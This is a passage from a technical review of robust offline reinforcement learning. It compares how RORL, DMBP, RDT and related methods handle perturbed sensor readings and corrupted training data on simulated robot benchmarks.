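The simpler attacks sample 50 false readings and keep the most harmful one. The gradient searches start from 20 false readings and make each more harmful over ten steps, which does far more damage. RORL leads by 7 to 12 points under the four attacks but by less than 4 under random noise.

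The Q-value attacks may understate RORL's lead over EDAC, because EDAC's uneven Q functions can mislead an attacker who relies on them, whereas RORL's smoother ones are more reliable. When the researchers swapped the Q functions used for the attacks, RORL's lead on Walker2d under the largest simple Q-value attack grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points.

Pessimism contributed more to RORL's robustness than smoothing did. On Walker2d, RORL averaged 71.2 over the five types of perturbation. This fell to 45.2 without the extra pessimism, 65.3 without policy smoothing and 68.7 without value smoothing. Adding only the smoothing terms to IQL helped slightly on Walker2d and Hopper and hardly at all on HalfCheetah. Adding them to EDAC lowered its overall performance under attack.

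RORL also did well with accurate readings, averaging 85.7 on 15 clean datasets, compared with a published 82.9 for EDAC. However, RORL smoothed over much smaller distances in those tests, at most 0.01 standard deviations instead of up to 0.07, so the 85.7 doesn't show how much the stronger smoothing lowers the score when the sensors work.

### DMBP: correcting the reading before the policy acts

*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) introduces a diffusion model-based predictor that leaves the policy unchanged. The predictor estimates the true state from the noisy observation and passes the estimate to the policy. It also uses the previous action and its own recent estimates, since a robot's last posture and torques largely determine its next posture.

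At each step, the diffusion model removes noise from the reading in several small stages. It does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results. A Hopper would need each averaged reading within 0.008 seconds.

Because each estimate feeds into the next, small errors can accumulate. Ordinary diffusion training gives the model the true earlier states, which it won't have when it runs. Yang and Xu instead train it over several consecutive steps on its own earlier estimates. In their tests on Hopper, errors accumulated severely with single-step training, and the benefit of longer sequences levelled off at about six steps.

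The table shows their results for policies trained on Hopper's clean medium-replay data. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each state dimension. BCQ, TD3+BC and diffusion Q-learning are offline algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

| Algorithm | Accurate readings | Noisy readings | Noisy readings with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 78.7 | 15.7 | 66.8 |
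| TD3+BC | 80.9 | 14.4 | 71.9 |
| Diffusion Q-learning | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 |
| CQL | 96.9 | 47.5 | 89.1 |
| RORL | 103.1 | 85.9 | 103.2 |

RORL is the only one of the five that keeps most of its score without DMBP, and adding DMBP restores the rest. But on expert data with the same noise, RORL's score drops from 110.4 to 24.1, and DMBP raises it only to 37.5. Expert data covers a narrow range of postures, which may give both methods too little to learn from.

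DMBP also helps against attacks, though less evenly. When the attacker chose the readings that changed the action most, DMBP raised CQL's score on Hopper's medium-replay data from 32.1 to 88.9, but it raised diffusion Q-learning's score only from 9.9 to 38.3.

These noise levels can't be compared directly with RORL's, because Yang and Xu add noise to the raw readings. In Hopper's medium-replay data, a noise level of 0.10 is about 0.6 standard deviations of torso height and 1.6 of tilt, but only 0.02 of the foot joint's angular velocity. The tilt noise is severe, since a tilt of 0.2 radians counts as a fall.

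DMBP can also fill in missing readings. When Yang and Xu hid one to five of the robots' state dimensions from the second step onwards, policies trained on medium-replay data lost little performance if they used DMBP.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) identifies two practical limits of DMBP. Used directly, DMBP relies on accurate initial states, and it performed poorly in the paper's tests, where the readings had an offset. The paper therefore forecasts the offset and subtracts it before passing the reading to DMBP. The second limit is that the user must set the number of denoising stages by hand for each size and type of noise.

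### Corrupted training data and false readings together

Xu and colleagues combined the two problems in further tests of RDT, their robust decision transformer. They trained each algorithm on data with random errors in the states, actions and rewards. They then perturbed the readings at scales of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, using two methods:

- **Random** draws one false reading from a box around the true state.
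- **Action difference** draws 50 and uses the one that most changes the action of a separate, pretrained IQL policy.

RDT remained stable on the tasks shown, even at a perturbation scale of 0.5. The decision transformer and Robust IQL lost much of their performance as the scale grew. RORL failed, although it was designed to handle perturbed observations.

Xu and colleagues blame the corrupted training data for RORL's failure. This is plausible, because RORL is an ensemble method whose smoothing terms don't reduce the influence of false records. If a recorded action has a false value, value smoothing even spreads that value to neighbouring states. UWMSG, another ensemble method, scored about zero on most of the Kitchen and Adroit tasks when the researchers corrupted only one component of the training data and left the test observations accurate.

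Dataset size is another possible cause. Xu and colleagues used very small Adroit datasets and don't report RORL's scores on them without corruption. In the original RORL tests, it scored 132.2 on the hammer task and 104.9 on the door task with full, clean expert datasets, but only 2.3 and 3.8 with much smaller datasets of human demonstrations. Behaviour cloning also scored close to zero on the human demonstrations, so they may simply be hard to learn from.

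In either case, the experiment provides little evidence about RORL's smoothing, because a policy that can't do the task with accurate readings can't get much worse when sensor noise is added.

RDT's result is more informative, but the attack on it was fairly weak. The attack used observations chosen to mislead an IQL policy, and these may not be the ones that would most mislead RDT. Yang, Bai and colleagues aimed their attacks at the policy under test, and doing the same with RDT would be a harder test of its stability.

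It's also unclear which part of RDT makes it stable. The plain decision transformer receives the same 20-step history, so access to earlier readings isn't enough to explain it. Embedding dropout is a likely candidate because it trains the network to work with incomplete inputs, but the published ablations don't test this because they use accurate readings at test time.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test after corrupting only the states, only the actions or only the rewards. RDT performed best in all three cases on Kitchen and Adroit. The training states were accurate when only the actions or rewards were corrupted, so RDT's lead can't come only from having seen false states in training.

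They leave improvements on the simulated robots to future work. Hopper would be a valuable addition because a single bad torque can make it fall and end the episode.

### Does either kind of robustness bring the other?

No published experiment shows that it does, and several results suggest that an algorithm can have one without the other.

EDAC is the clearest example of test-time robustness without training-time robustness. The ten-network version averaged 85.1 on the three robots' medium datasets with accurate readings and 75.5 with random sensor noise. In the main corruption comparison, EDAC averaged about 1 when 30% of the states in its training data were randomly corrupted. The datasets differed, and the training noise was larger, up to one standard deviation compared with 0.3 for the sensor noise. But the sensor noise affected every reading, not just 30% of them.

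Robust IQL best illustrates the reverse. Its Huber loss and quantile limit the influence of false records on the value estimates, but neither requires the policy to choose similar actions in similar states. This is consistent with its decline in the combined test, though that test used Kitchen and Adroit, which aren't the tasks where it tolerates corruption best.

Tolerance of corrupted data could still plausibly carry over to perturbed observations. A log with random errors in its states pairs each recorded action with slightly altered states, which resembles the way RORL trains. The flattening effect of noisy inputs could also incidentally make a policy smoother. However, the decision transformer and Robust IQL still lost performance under noisy observations after training on such data. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*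 seeks smoothness with respect to the network's weights, which doesn't guarantee similar actions for similar observations.

Researchers could measure transfer by training each algorithm on a clean and a corrupted version of the same dataset, then testing both policies with accurate and perturbed readings. If tolerance carried over, the algorithms whose performance fell least with corrupted training data would also tend to be those whose performance fell least with perturbed readings. Xu and colleagues' test covers only the policies trained on corrupted data. Training takes most of the computing time, so the extra tests would add little to it.

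Another approach is to handle corrupted training data and perturbed observations separately. Liu and colleagues, two of whom developed DMBP, point out that it needs clean training data. A user could therefore repair the log with ADG, the method Liu and colleagues propose, then train both a policy and DMBP on the result and use DMBP to correct readings during operation. Errors that ADG missed could still affect both the policy and DMBP. Correcting readings during operation would also be harder than repairing the log, because ADG can use the five steps after a suspect reading as well as the five before it, while only earlier steps are available during operation.
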